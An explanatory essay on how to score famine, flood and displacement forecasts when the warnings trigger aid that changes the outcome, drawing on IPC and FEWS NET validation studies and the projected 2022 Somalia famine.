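# Scoring forecasts that trigger actions which change the outcome: famine, flood and displacement early warning

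## Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Humanitarian early warning means forecasting famines, floods and mass displacement early enough for governments and aid agencies to act. Those actions can make the forecasts hard to score. Suppose analysts warn in June that a district will fall into a food emergency by October. Donors believe them, and cash and grain reach the district in August. In October, surveyors find people who are poor and short of food, but no emergency. Judged only by the June warning and the October survey, the forecast was wrong. But the aid it prompted may have prevented the emergency, or the emergency may never have been coming, and the survey results would look the same in both cases.

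The question has become more pressing because agencies now tie money to forecasts in advance. In this approach, called anticipatory action, they plan aid beforehand and deliver it on a forecast, before a disaster or its worst effects. The trigger is the forecast threshold at which the money is released. A practitioner interviewed in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes* said that planners first settle the triggers, who monitors them, who gets what and when, and how much it will cost. Once they have the funding, they watch the forecasts with governments. When a forecast meets the threshold, they send out an activation notice, which unlocks the funds.

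*The long road to acting ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces anticipatory action to a long run of warnings that failed to bring a timely response, partly for lack of money and political will. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), the number of active frameworks (the advance agreements that contain the triggers) rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025. Agencies activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries that year and released almost $120 million. Under the older arrangement, donors decided whether to act on a warning, whereas these frameworks are designed to release money when a forecast meets the trigger.

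How people judge such forecasts affects whether anyone acts on the next one. A Chatham House paper argued that decision-makers in the humanitarian system already lean towards delay because the rewards for averting a crisis are vague and small, while the downsides of acting on a crisis that never arrives are clear. A scoring method that counts every averted crisis as a mistake makes that imbalance worse.

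### The hunger scale

Food crisis forecasters usually predict a step on the scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which a partnership of agencies first developed in Somalia in 2004. The descriptions below follow *What is the IPC?*, an explainer from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a forecasting service funded by the US government.

| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
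|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | They meet food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | They have barely adequate food and cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | They have gaps in their food, with high or above-usual acute malnutrition, or they just get by through using up the assets they live from |
| 4 | Emergency | They have large gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or they avoid the worst only through emergency measures and selling off assets |
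| 5 | Famine | They have an extreme lack of food after exhausting every way of coping; starvation, destitution and death are evident |

Analysts give an area the highest phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. A district with 10 percent of its people in Phase 4 (Emergency) and another 15 percent in Phase 3 (Crisis) is therefore in Phase 3 overall.

The stricter test for Famine requires that at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Analysts classify Famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence that all three thresholds have been reached, and "with reasonable evidence" when they have clear evidence for two and reasonably judge that the third has likely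 been reached. The IPC uses the word Catastrophe for households that are in Phase 5 when their area is not. An independent Famine Review Committee then examines the Famine finding. Governments and senior United Nations figures make the formal declaration, as Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) explains.

Two of the three thresholds measure physical harm that has already happened, so by the time anyone can confirm a Famine, many people have died. Analysts who want to prevent one have to work from forecasts, and the IPC has two kinds. A projection gives the phase that analysts think most likely, on stated assumptions that include how much aid will arrive. A "risk of Famine" statement describes a worse scenario that has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely. Scorers need to treat the two differently. If analysts state a risk of Famine and no Famine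 follows, the outcome is the one they thought more likely, and because the statement gives no numerical probability, a single case can hardly count against it. Food Security Portal reports that analysts identified such a risk in four countries or territories at some point in 2026, including Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan.

Projections of Famine are rarer and bolder. The IPC's October 2024 fact sheet (IPC, 2024) lists four confirmed Famines in the preceding 15 years: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. It also lists three projected Famines that were not on the confirmed list, in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Palestine in 2024. (The committee did confirm Famine in Gaza in 2025.) A simple count would treat all three projections as errors, because it does not consider whether aid prevented Famine.

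### How ordinary scoring works, and what aid does to it

The simplest way to check warnings is to sort them into hits, where the event follows a warning, false alarms, where a warning is followed by nothing, and misses, where the event happens without a warning. Probability forecasts need a finer measure, usually the Brier score. The score for one case is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scorers average this over many cases, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast made with no information.

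The Brier score is popular because it is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. This takes one line to show. A forecaster who believes the chance is $q$ and reports $p$ expects

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting $p=q$, which makes the first term zero. This argument requires $q$ to stay fixed while the forecaster chooses $p$. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

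Now take 100 districts. In each one the chance of an emergency (Phase 4 or worse) is 0.7 without aid and 0.2 with it. These are the expected Brier scores for two forecasters, one who gives 0.7 for every district and one who gives 0.2:

| Forecast for every district | Nobody sends aid (70 emergencies expected) | Every district gets aid (20 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

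Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7, which is exactly the risk without aid, and aid would lower that risk to 0.2. If nobody acts, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If everyone acts, it is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. Of that 0.41, no forecaster could avoid 0.16. The other 0.25 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.2, which is the effect of the aid. The more the aid reduces the risk, the worse the expected score of the forecaster whose warning prompted it.

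Suppose a forecaster warns of an emergency in each of 100 districts, of which about 70 would have one without aid and about 20 would have one with it. If all 100 get aid, the record will show about 20 hits and 80 false alarms. Assuming aid never causes an emergency, about 50 of those false alarms are emergencies that aid prevented, and the other 30 are districts that would not have had one anyway. The outcome data can't be used to determine which districts belong to which group.

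The other forecaster, who gives 0.2, does best when aid arrives, with a score of 0.16. Yet few donors would send aid to a district because of a 20 percent risk, so this forecaster's success depends on somebody else having raised the alarm. If aid does not arrive, the same forecast gets the worst score in the table, 0.46. A forecaster who understands hunger perfectly can still get this score by overestimating how much aid donors will send.

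### When the forecast pulls the trigger

So far aid has come or not come regardless of the forecast. Suppose instead that the agencies send aid to a district only if its forecast exceeds 0.5. Any forecast above 0.5 then brings aid, which lowers the true chance to 0.2, while any forecast at or below 0.5 keeps aid away and leaves the chance at 0.7. No forecast equals the chance that it brings about.

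A forecaster who cares only about the score would publish exactly 0.50, which has the best (lowest) expected Brier score of any single number, 0.25. No aid would flow, and about 70 districts would have emergencies. Publishing 0.51 would release the aid and reduce that number to about 20, but the expected score would rise by 0.006, to roughly 0.256. A forecaster whose salary depended on the score would therefore have a reason not to publish the forecast that prevents 50 emergencies.

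Social scientists have worried for about a century that forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the problem with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority changes the behaviour it describes and so undoes itself. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1936 of the "self-defeating prediction". Econlib illustrates Merton's idea with the warnings that population growth would end in mass starvation. Those warnings helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. Merton's better-known phrase, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", came in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives its original sense as a false belief that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true.

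Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts the same year, gave the first formal answers to Morgenstern. They showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast on its horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on its vertical axis. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

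Suppose donors to the 100 districts give up the trigger and scale their aid to the forecast, so that the chance of an emergency falls linearly from 0.7 at a forecast of 0 to 0.2 at a forecast of 1. A forecast $p$ then matches the risk it produces when $p = 0.7 - 0.5p$, which gives about 0.47. A forecaster who publishes 0.47 for every district can expect about 47 emergencies and can then claim to have been right. That forecast is honest, but full aid would have left about 20 emergencies, 27 fewer.

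A trigger removes even that solution, because the response jumps at 0.5 instead of changing continuously. Even continuity may not be enough when forecasts have to be statistically correct across a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy.

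In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the subject to machine learning under the name performative prediction. A performative forecast is one that affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed, including work on models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the models themselves have altered. It gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route out of a concert, which then slows down because so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest.

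*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to the case with a jump, where no single number works but a randomised forecast can match the outcome on average. In the 100 districts, the forecaster could publish 0.50 for 61 districts picked at random and 0.51 for the other 39, which then receive aid. About 50 emergencies follow, in line with the average forecast of 0.504. The forecasts are still far off within each group, since emergencies strike about 70 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. The score is about 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who knows nothing.

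In Perdomo's own, starker example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to one half, and one point below it for higher forecasts. The randomised forecast, which stays close to one half, matches the outcomes on average but has the worst possible squared error, about 0.25. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because the chance of the event moves with the forecast. If the event were a famine, those two forecasts would be equally accurate, even though the chance of famine would be 1% under the first and 99% under the second. Perdomo concludes that matching outcomes is too weak an aim for a forecaster whose forecasts also affect them.

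### Three things a forecast can be about

Much of the trouble goes away once the forecaster states which question the number answers. In the 100 districts there are three candidates.

A forecast may give the probability of what will actually happen, in which case it has to include a guess about aid. If the probability is 0.7 without aid and 0.2 with it, a forecaster who thinks aid is as likely as not should give 0.45. Surveyors can check this forecast against what they find, but the check tests the forecaster's knowledge of donors as well as of hunger. IPC projections are of this type because the analysts build expected aid into them.

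The number may instead be the probability of the outcome without action, which is 0.7 here. A donor deciding whether to step in wants to know this first. Nobody can check it directly in a district that receives aid, but some forecasters publish a rough version anyway. In one set of maps, FEWS NET puts an exclamation mark on each area that would probably be at least one phase worse without current aid, or without planned aid that is likely to be funded and delivered. Each mark is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the action had been different.

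Finally, the forecaster can give a probability for each action, such as 0.7 without aid and 0.2 with it. This is a conditional forecast, and it can stay correct even when it triggers action. Boeken and colleagues show why with a stylised epidemic in which officials order social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and many infections occur exactly when there is no distancing. Every single number is wrong, for the same reason as before, but the pair "many without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do. This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action, and that nothing else influence both the action and the outcome. If grain traders raise their prices on hearing of a projected Famine, or families leave early, the forecast also affects the outcome in other ways, and the pair may be wrong too. Scoring is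 also harder, since only one half of each district's pair can be observed, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not in general reward forecasters for a correct pair.

The pair is also the only one of the three that helps decide whether aid is worth sending, because that depends on the gap between the two probabilities and the cost of the aid. Aid that cuts the chance of an emergency from 0.7 to 0.2 in one district lowers the risk ten times as much as aid that cuts it from 0.9 to 0.85 in another. A forecaster who predicts only the risk without aid would give priority to the second district.

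### Floods and hunger

This problem does not usually arise when forecasting the height of a river. If the forecast is that the water will pass six metres on Thursday, agencies can move families and hand out cash on Wednesday without changing the river's level, so Thursday's gauge reading can still be used to score the forecast. (There are exceptions, such as when a dam operator reads the forecast and lets water out early.) A forecast of a physical event such as the river level is a hazard forecast, while an impact forecast predicts harm to people. The World Meteorological Organization's page *Impact-Based Forecast and Warning Services* describes the move from hazard to impact forecasts as going from what the weather will be to what it will do.

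A relationship in the survey report *What the weather will do* makes the difference exact:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Exposure}.$$

Evacuation lowers exposure by moving people out of the flood's path. Cash that lets a family buy food or protect its animals lowers vulnerability. Neither changes the hazard, so hydrologists can still score river forecasts with hits, false alarms and Brier scores after every activation. These scores measure only the hazard, not whether the flood would have hurt anyone without early action or whether the cash helped.

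Weather services and aid agencies have been moving towards impact forecasts, as Jaime and colleagues recount, because people can do more with them. But this shift also brings forecasts closer to predicting the quantity that aid is supposed to change.

Food aid already changes the outcomes that hunger forecasts predict. The IPC phases record what families eat, whether their children waste and how many people die, and aid affects all three. A forecaster can be scored normally on whether the rains fail, but not on the phase that follows if aid has reached the district before then. Ordinary scoring is fair where little or no aid arrives, but those districts are a skewed sample. Donors consider the forecasts when choosing where to send food, and the districts they pass over may be the ones forecasters thought safest or the ones no convoy could reach.

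## FEWS NET's record of projecting food crises

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of hunger forecasts comes from FEWS NET, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) founded in 1985. It publishes assessments of current conditions alongside its projections, so outsiders can check whether a projected phase matched the phase that analysts later assigned. They find more projections that were too high than too low. Whether this excess reflects emergencies that aid prevented depends on how much aid the analysts had already allowed for in their projections.

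### How analysts build a projection

FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes the method as an "if-then" statement made rigorous by analysis. Every four months, analysts follow eight steps for each area of concern. They set the limits of the scenario, classify current food security, and write down assumptions about the months ahead. They work out how those assumptions would affect poor households' income and then their food. They use this to classify the households and the area as a whole, then list events that could change the scenario.

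When forecasters expect poor rains in a herding district, analysts might assume that pasture will fail, goats will sell for less and grain will cost more. They then estimate how far short of its needs a poor family that sells goats to buy grain would fall, and how it would respond. If enough families would end up in Phase 4 (Emergency), the analysts project that phase for the district.

FEWS NET issues these outlooks each February, June and October. Each assesses current conditions and gives a near-term projection for roughly the next four months and a medium-term projection for the four after that. The map shows the phase from the most likely scenario. Analysts consider less likely scenarios in the last step, when they also decide whether to state a risk of Famine. FEWS NET (2025) requires a moderate likelihood for that statement. Since the map gives one phase for each area and no probability,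 researchers cannot calculate a Brier score from it, so they count how often the phase was right.

### The aid already in the projection

Analysts include food aid in a projection only if it is already arriving, or if agencies have planned it and will probably deliver it. This excludes aid that donors would decide on only after reading the projection.

FEWS NET's maps use food bags to show the size of this aid. A white bag marks an area where at least 25 percent of households get between a quarter and half of their calories from aid, and a grey bag marks an area where at least 25 percent get half or more. The exclamation mark shows a judgement about the aid's effect.

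In June 2026, FEWS NET (2026) projected "Crisis!" from June to September for Karo-Peli, a province of Burkina Faso, assuming that planned food aid would arrive. The analysts expected Phase 3 (Crisis) with the aid and Phase 4 (Emergency) or worse without it. If assessors find Phase 3, scorers will count the projection as correct, even if aid prevented an Emergency. If the aid never arrives and the province reaches Phase 4, scorers will count the projection as too low, although the analysts may have been wrong only about the aid.

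FEWS NET's headcounts and maps account for food aid differently. FEWS NET (2026) defines the population in need as everyone estimated to be in Phase 3 or worse, including people who already receive food aid, and analysts have to estimate how much larger the number might be without that aid. A table in FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) puts the June figure for Sudan at 21 to 22 million people and gives each country's highest expected phase after planned and likely aid deliveries. A survey of families who have been eating donated grain records conditions after aid has arrived, so it can test the phase fairly directly but not the headcount.

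Under the IPC's technical manual, a team drawn from government, United Nations agencies, charities and technical institutions examines the evidence together and seeks consensus on the classification. The team need not be unanimous. An organisation that disagrees can have its view documented and, in a dispute over Phase 4, can ask for an outside review. FEWS NET uses the same scale and many of the same rules, but its own analysts decide the classification, so it calls its work "IPC-compatible". According to *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026), IPC teams concentrate on current conditions and whether they will improve or worsen, while FEWS NET's analysts concentrate on forecasting shocks such as failed rains, price rises and fighting.

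### What the validation studies found

In 2012, Hillbruner and Moloney reviewed the warnings FEWS NET issued before the 2011 famine in Somalia and judged them timely and accurate. Decision-makers had not acted on the warnings, so there was little early aid that could have made the forecasts wrong.

In 2019, Choularton and Krishnamurthy compared FEWS NET's projections for Ethiopian districts with the assessments that followed. Most of the projections were right, though accuracy varied between regions and did not improve over the years. In 2020, they and Kareiva extended the comparison to the Greater Horn of Africa and traced most of the error to weather disasters and conflict that analysts had not foreseen. Uncertainty about the weather mattered about twice as much as conflict. The least accurate seasons included those during the strong El Niño of 2015–16, when a warming of the Pacific disrupted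 rainfall.

The widest study is *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021), which covers 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. Backer and Billing compared medium-term projections with later assessments in map cells half a degree across, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and found that the two agreed 84 percent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and when the two differed, the projected phase was more often the higher one. Most of the areas that FEWS NET covers are not in crisis at any given time, so the 84 percent is a poor guide to accuracy in the areas donors worry about most.

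*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) compared FEWS NET's projections with forecasts that need no expertise, which earlier counts had not done. It covered near-term projections since 2016 for 24 African countries and Yemen, using FEWS NET's own small units, each the part of a district within one zone where people make their living in similar ways. FEWS NET was right 78 percent of the time. Copying the previous period's phase was right 76 percent of the time, taking the worse of the previous two periods 74 percent, and copying the same season of the year before 67 percent.

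FEWS NET's average lead of two points doesn't show how often it sees a change coming, which is what donors most need to know. If copying the last phase works 76 percent of the time, the phase changed in about 24 percent of cases. If FEWS NET was right about every area that stayed the same, it needed to predict only one change in twelve to reach 78 percent overall. If it was right about 90 percent of the unchanged areas, it must have predicted 40 percent of the changes. The published averages are consistent with either record. Aid also biases the comparison against FEWS NET. When extra food keeps a district in Phase 3 that analysts expected to reach Phase 4, the copying rule is scored as correct and FEWS NET as wrong.

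Bertetti and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely between countries, from about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon to 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. Uganda is in Phase 1 most of the time, so forecasters can often be right by predicting no change. Fighting accounts for most of South Sudan's low score. In Somalia, accuracy in late 2019 was among the lowest on record, after a long drought gave way to unexpectedly heavy rain and floods that displaced people.

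Seyffer and colleagues made the first comparison of FEWS NET's accuracy with the IPC's, covering only Somalia from 2017 to 2025. For each district, they compared the phase projected for the largest area with the phase that covered the largest area in a later assessment by the same system.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projected and assessed phase agree | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection too high | 26.6% | 22.0% |
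| Projection too low | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Average phase, current assessments | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Average phase, projections | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| How far ahead the projections look | Usually 4 to 8 months | About 1 to 6 months |
| Rounds of projections checked | 24 | 12 |

The 2.7-point difference in agreement is no reason to prefer the IPC, because FEWS NET was projecting further ahead. Reporting schedules also forced the researchers to check each FEWS NET projection in the first month it covered and each IPC projection in the month after it expired. And they had no usable IPC data from June 2021 to July 2022, a period of severe drought.

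Accuracy by phase is more worrying for anyone who wants to tie funding to these forecasts. When either system projected Phase 3 or 4, it was right less than half the time, and a projection of Phase 4 was more often followed by a lower phase than by Phase 4. But for both systems, more than nine in ten misses were off by only one phase.

### The later assessment as a yardstick

All of these scores measure how well a projection agrees with a later assessment, and in every study FEWS NET made both. Its analysts may use the same sources and assumptions each time, so Seyffer and colleagues describe their result as a check of internal consistency, not an independent validation.

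The assessments are partly estimates themselves. FEWS NET explains that household surveys typically happen only once a year, so analysts sometimes have to extrapolate from them, and may infer conditions in one area from a similar one. If analysts wrongly project an Emergency in a remote district and no survey team gets there, they may well assess it as an Emergency when the time comes, and scorers would then count the projection as correct.

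The IPC assessments used to score projections may also underestimate hunger. Hope Michelson, Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* reports that the assessments put 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the researchers estimated 293.1 million from the underlying data. Many assessments also fell just under the 20 percent line that separates Phase 2 from Phase 3, and few fell on it or just above it. People who use IPC figures had expected them to be too high. In the team's manuscript, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, one donor remarks that committee members have a motive to inflate numbers to attract money.

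If later assessments are too low, some projections that scorers marked as too high were correct. It is hard to judge how many, because the study covers the IPC's assessments and not FEWS NET's. In Somalia the two systems gave nearly the same average phase for current conditions, so if one is too low there, the other probably is too. The study's higher estimate is also uncertain, because it averages survey indicators that often contradict one another, and nobody can observe the true number directly.

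### Why projections run high

FEWS NET's projections already include the aid that analysts expect, so they should be right when aid arrives as planned. Michelson said of hunger assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong", but that would hold for forecasts of what will happen without aid. Aid can explain why a FEWS NET projection overstated hunger only if more aid arrived, or it worked better, than the analysts had assumed. If less arrived, the projection should understate hunger.

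The exclamation marks allow a rough sorting because FEWS NET also puts them on its maps of current conditions. In April 2022, the *Mozambique Food Security Outlook Update* (2022) credited regular food distributions with keeping parts of Cabo Delgado, a province in conflict, at "Stressed!". Analysts can base such judgements on household surveys, using a method in FEWS NET's *Guidance Documents* for estimating whether recent aid has changed the phase.

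| Projected | Later assessed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3! | Aid beyond what analysts assumed may have averted an Emergency |
| 4 | 3 | Current aid was not what kept the phase down; caution or error is more likely |
| 4! | 3! | Analysts counted on aid from the start; it explains the miss only if more arrived than they assumed |
| 3! | 3! | A hit, and an Emergency that aid probably averted |
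| 3! | 4 | The aid that analysts counted on may have fallen short |

The fourth row shows why the number of over-projections is a poor measure of averted events. If the analysts are right about the aid, the events it averts appear among the hits.

A better test would use the amounts of aid. FEWS NET's *Humanitarian Food Assistance* data have separate entries for the current situation, the near-term projection and the medium-term projection. Researchers could subtract the aid that analysts assumed for an area from the aid recorded there once the period arrived, then sort the projections by the difference. If extra aid caused the over-projections, they should be more common where deliveries exceeded the assumption. Over-projections in areas where deliveries matched the assumption would need another explanation.

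Suppose analysts project Phase 4 for 100 areas. Forty of them then get more aid than the analysts assumed, and 28 of those 40 end up below Phase 4. The other 60 get the aid the analysts assumed, and 24 of them, or 40 percent, also end up below Phase 4. At the same rate, 16 of the 28 over-projections in the first group would have happened without the extra aid, which leaves 12 that the extra aid could account for. The other 40 of the 52 over-projections would have other causes.

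These figures are invented, and the real calculation would face confounding, a bias that arises when the places that get extra aid differ in risk from those that do not. Donors may send extra aid where the rains turned out worse than forecast. Such a district might reach Phase 4 as projected, but without the extra aid it would have reached Phase 5, and the test would miss the aid's effect. Or the extra aid may go where roads are open and fighting has died down, and the phase there might have been lower than projected even without it. Researchers would need to compare areas with the same projected phase and similar rains, prices and conflict since the projection.

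Neither Bertetti's team nor Seyffer's ran this test. Backer and Billing found that accuracy appeared to be linked to differences in humanitarian response, but that does not settle the question, because analysts had already built some of the aid into their projections. Seyffer and colleagues thought it unlikely that aid explained much of the excess in Somalia, because agencies had carried out little anticipatory action there during those years. That reason is not enough, because projections also reach donors who fund ordinary relief, which can lower the phase without being released by a trigger.

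They preferred to explain the excess as precaution, on the grounds that missing a crisis is worse than raising a false alarm. That may be right, but they inferred it from the pattern of errors, not from anything analysts told them, and FEWS NET's stated rule is to publish the most likely scenario. The pattern has other possible causes. Suppose analysts believe a district has a 45 percent chance of Phase 4, a 40 percent chance of Phase 3 and a 15 percent chance of Phase 2. They publish Phase 4 because it is the most likely. In 55 percent of such cases the district will end up in a lower phase, even though the analysts were neither cautious nor mistaken.

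A projection of Phase 1 can never be too high, and a projection of Phase 5 can never be too low. Any imperfect forecast on the five-phase scale would therefore show, to some extent, the pattern seen in Somalia, where errors ran upwards among severe projections and downwards among mild ones. This does not explain why the projections for Somalia were too high overall, because they averaged between Phase 2 and Phase 3, where there is more room to be too low than too high. Consistent caution does not fully explain the errors either, because in some periods most of the wrong projections were too low.

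Plain error has the most direct evidence, since researchers have often been able to identify what the analysts got wrong. In mid-2020, FEWS NET projected Emergency for the autumn in parts of Yemen and Sudan, but conditions there did not reach that level. That season's error was the worst in Bertetti and colleagues' data, and they attributed most of it to overestimating the immediate effect of Covid-19. In Somalia, the largest errors came towards the end of the 2017 and 2021–2023 droughts or just after them. In one period in 2018, conditions in more than 30 districts were less severe than FEWS NET had projected. Seyffer and colleagues concluded that analysts tend to expect the effects of a drought to last longer than they do.

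Relief may peak as a drought ends. When FEWS NET (2022) projected another Famine in Somalia, it recalled that the Famine declared in 2011 had ended largely because help came quickly after the declaration. A run of over-projections at the end of a drought could therefore reflect aid that arrived late in the drought as easily as analysts who were slow to see recovery. Comparing the aid that the projections assumed with the aid delivered could distinguish these explanations, which is not possible from the timing alone.

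### The 2025 shutdown

FEWS NET suspended its work in early 2025, during the US government's review of foreign aid. It resumed reporting in early May, according to its *Global Food Security Update* (2025). The gap came as Sudan was approaching its hungriest season. Devex reported in March that FEWS NET's data was no longer available, that the Sudanese government had suspended its part in the IPC process, and that fighting had forced Médecins Sans Frontières out of Zamzam, a camp where Famine had been declared the year before. The IPC was not a secure fallback, because the same cuts were hurting organisations that supply it. Action Against Hunger told Devex that it could no longer support the IPC as fully as it wished and would probably struggle to carry out field surveys.

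By then, agencies were using FEWS NET's projections in their triggers. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approved a drought plan for Somalia in 2024 that releases money only when a drought forecast and a population-weighted index built from FEWS NET's projections both pass their thresholds. Without FEWS NET, nobody can calculate the index. In Zimbabwe, an IFRC plan starts some of its food measures when FEWS NET projects Phase 4.

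IPC projections could replace the missing FEWS NET ones, since both use the same scale. However, Seyffer and colleagues found that in some districts of southern and central Somalia, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse in 20 to 30 percent of months, while the IPC did so in 0 to 10 percent. A trigger set at Phase 4 would have fired far less often there on IPC data. The money might also come later, because the IPC projects less far ahead and usually publishes only two analyses of Somalia a year.

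An agency can lower the threshold until the IPC version would have fired as often as the FEWS NET version did over past years. That keeps the budget steady, but the agency still would not know which version fired in the right places. If FEWS NET's extra Phase 4 projections were mostly errors, switching to the IPC at the old threshold would reduce how often the agency acts in vain, meaning on a forecast of an event that would not have happened anyway. If donors read those projections and sent enough food to prevent the emergencies, the switch would remove the warnings that had worked.

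## Somalia: the famine projected for late 2022

An accuracy rate counts every over-projection the same way, so finding out why one happened means studying the individual case. The best-known case in Somalia is the Famine that analysts projected for the last three months of 2022. Nobody classified a Famine in those months. Much more aid arrived than the analysts had assumed and the rains were less bad than forecasters expected, but tens of thousands of people still died.

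### The September projection

Somalia has two rainy seasons, the gu from April to June and the deyr from October to December. By mid-2022, four seasons in a row had been poor. In July, Somalia's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU) surveyed rural families who lived from crops and herds in the southern districts of Baidoa and Burhakaba, and people who had recently fled to camps around Baidoa town. Among the rural families, 24.9 percent of young children were acutely malnourished and 1.69 people in every 10,000 were dying each day. In the camps, the figures were 28.6 percent and 1.11. Both groups were below the Famine thresholds of 30 percent and 2 deaths, so analysts classified them as Phase 4 (Emergency).

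FEWS NET's *Without urgent assistance, Somalia is projected to face its second Famine* (2022), published on 5 September, projected Famine for all three groups between October and December, on the stated assumption that very little food aid would arrive in November and December. The World Food Programme (WFP) had reported that money for its cash transfers would run short in October and run out in the following two months. Grain could not be trucked in instead because fighting had cut off too much of the area.

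The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022), published the same day, gives more weight to the causes of hunger than to the July survey, which had found almost nobody in Phase 5. Climate forecasters saw a 65 percent chance that the deyr rains would fail, and two failed seasons had been enough to cause famine in 2010–11. A day's labour or a goat bought nearly as little grain as in 2011, when deaths followed the fall in purchasing power by about five months. More than 87,000 people had reached Baidoa in August alone.

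The committee then looked at the aid plans, under which agencies expected to reach 62 percent of Baidoa's population in October, 16 percent in November and 13 percent in December. In Burhakaba they expected coverage to fall from 64 percent to 6 percent. Much of the aid still planned for Baidoa would leave less for neighbouring districts, and the committee thought this would drive more people into Baidoa's camps. It concluded that Famine was the most likely outcome during the period, probably towards the end, and that it would last until at least March 2023.

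The committee used expert judgement to project "Famine Likely" for the parts of both districts that surveyors could not enter, many of them controlled by the armed group al-Shabaab. This part of the projection can't be scored because nobody surveyed those areas afterwards.

One member dissented about the camps, arguing that the death rate there would have to almost double to reach the threshold even though the cholera outbreak behind most of the recent deaths was fading, measles had subsided and the camps had better health services than the countryside. The rest of the committee thought new arrivals would overwhelm those services.

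The whole committee also warned of "not quite famine", in which malnutrition and deaths could stay just below the famine thresholds for a long time among twice as many people as in 2011, and total deaths could be as high as they were then.

### What happened instead

The expected collapse in aid did not happen. The table compares the September plans with the committee's December findings, both given as the share of the population receiving food aid.

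| | April–June 2022 | July–September | Planned for November–December | Reported for October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidoa | 43% | 65% | 13–16% | 94% |
| Burhakaba | 6% | 43% | 6% | 105% |

A figure of 105 percent means that agencies counted more recipients than the estimated population, so these numbers are rough. Even so, agencies reported three to four times the planned coverage, which averaged about 30 percent in Baidoa and 25 percent in Burhakaba over the three months. About 90 percent of the aid was cash.

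The committee finished its second review on 1 December. According to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022), this time the December edition, three of the four main assumptions behind the September projection had failed. Aid had grown, the rains were poor but less so than forecast, and most prices had levelled off, though at a very high level. Only the fear of epidemics had come true, with a measles outbreak that killed many people. The committee agreed with the country's analysts that the areas were in Phase 4, and it relied mainly on surveys from October:

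| | Acutely malnourished children, July to October | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Deaths per 10,000 under-fives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Baidoa and Burhakaba | 24.9% to 19.3% | 1.69 to 1.16 | 3.72 to 1.95 |
| Camps in Baidoa | 28.6% to 21.2% | 1.11 to 1.84 | 2.43 to 4.86 |
| Camps in Mogadishu | 26.6% to 24.5% | 0.87 to 1.48 | 1.94 to 4.19 |
| Famine level | 30% | 2 | 4 |

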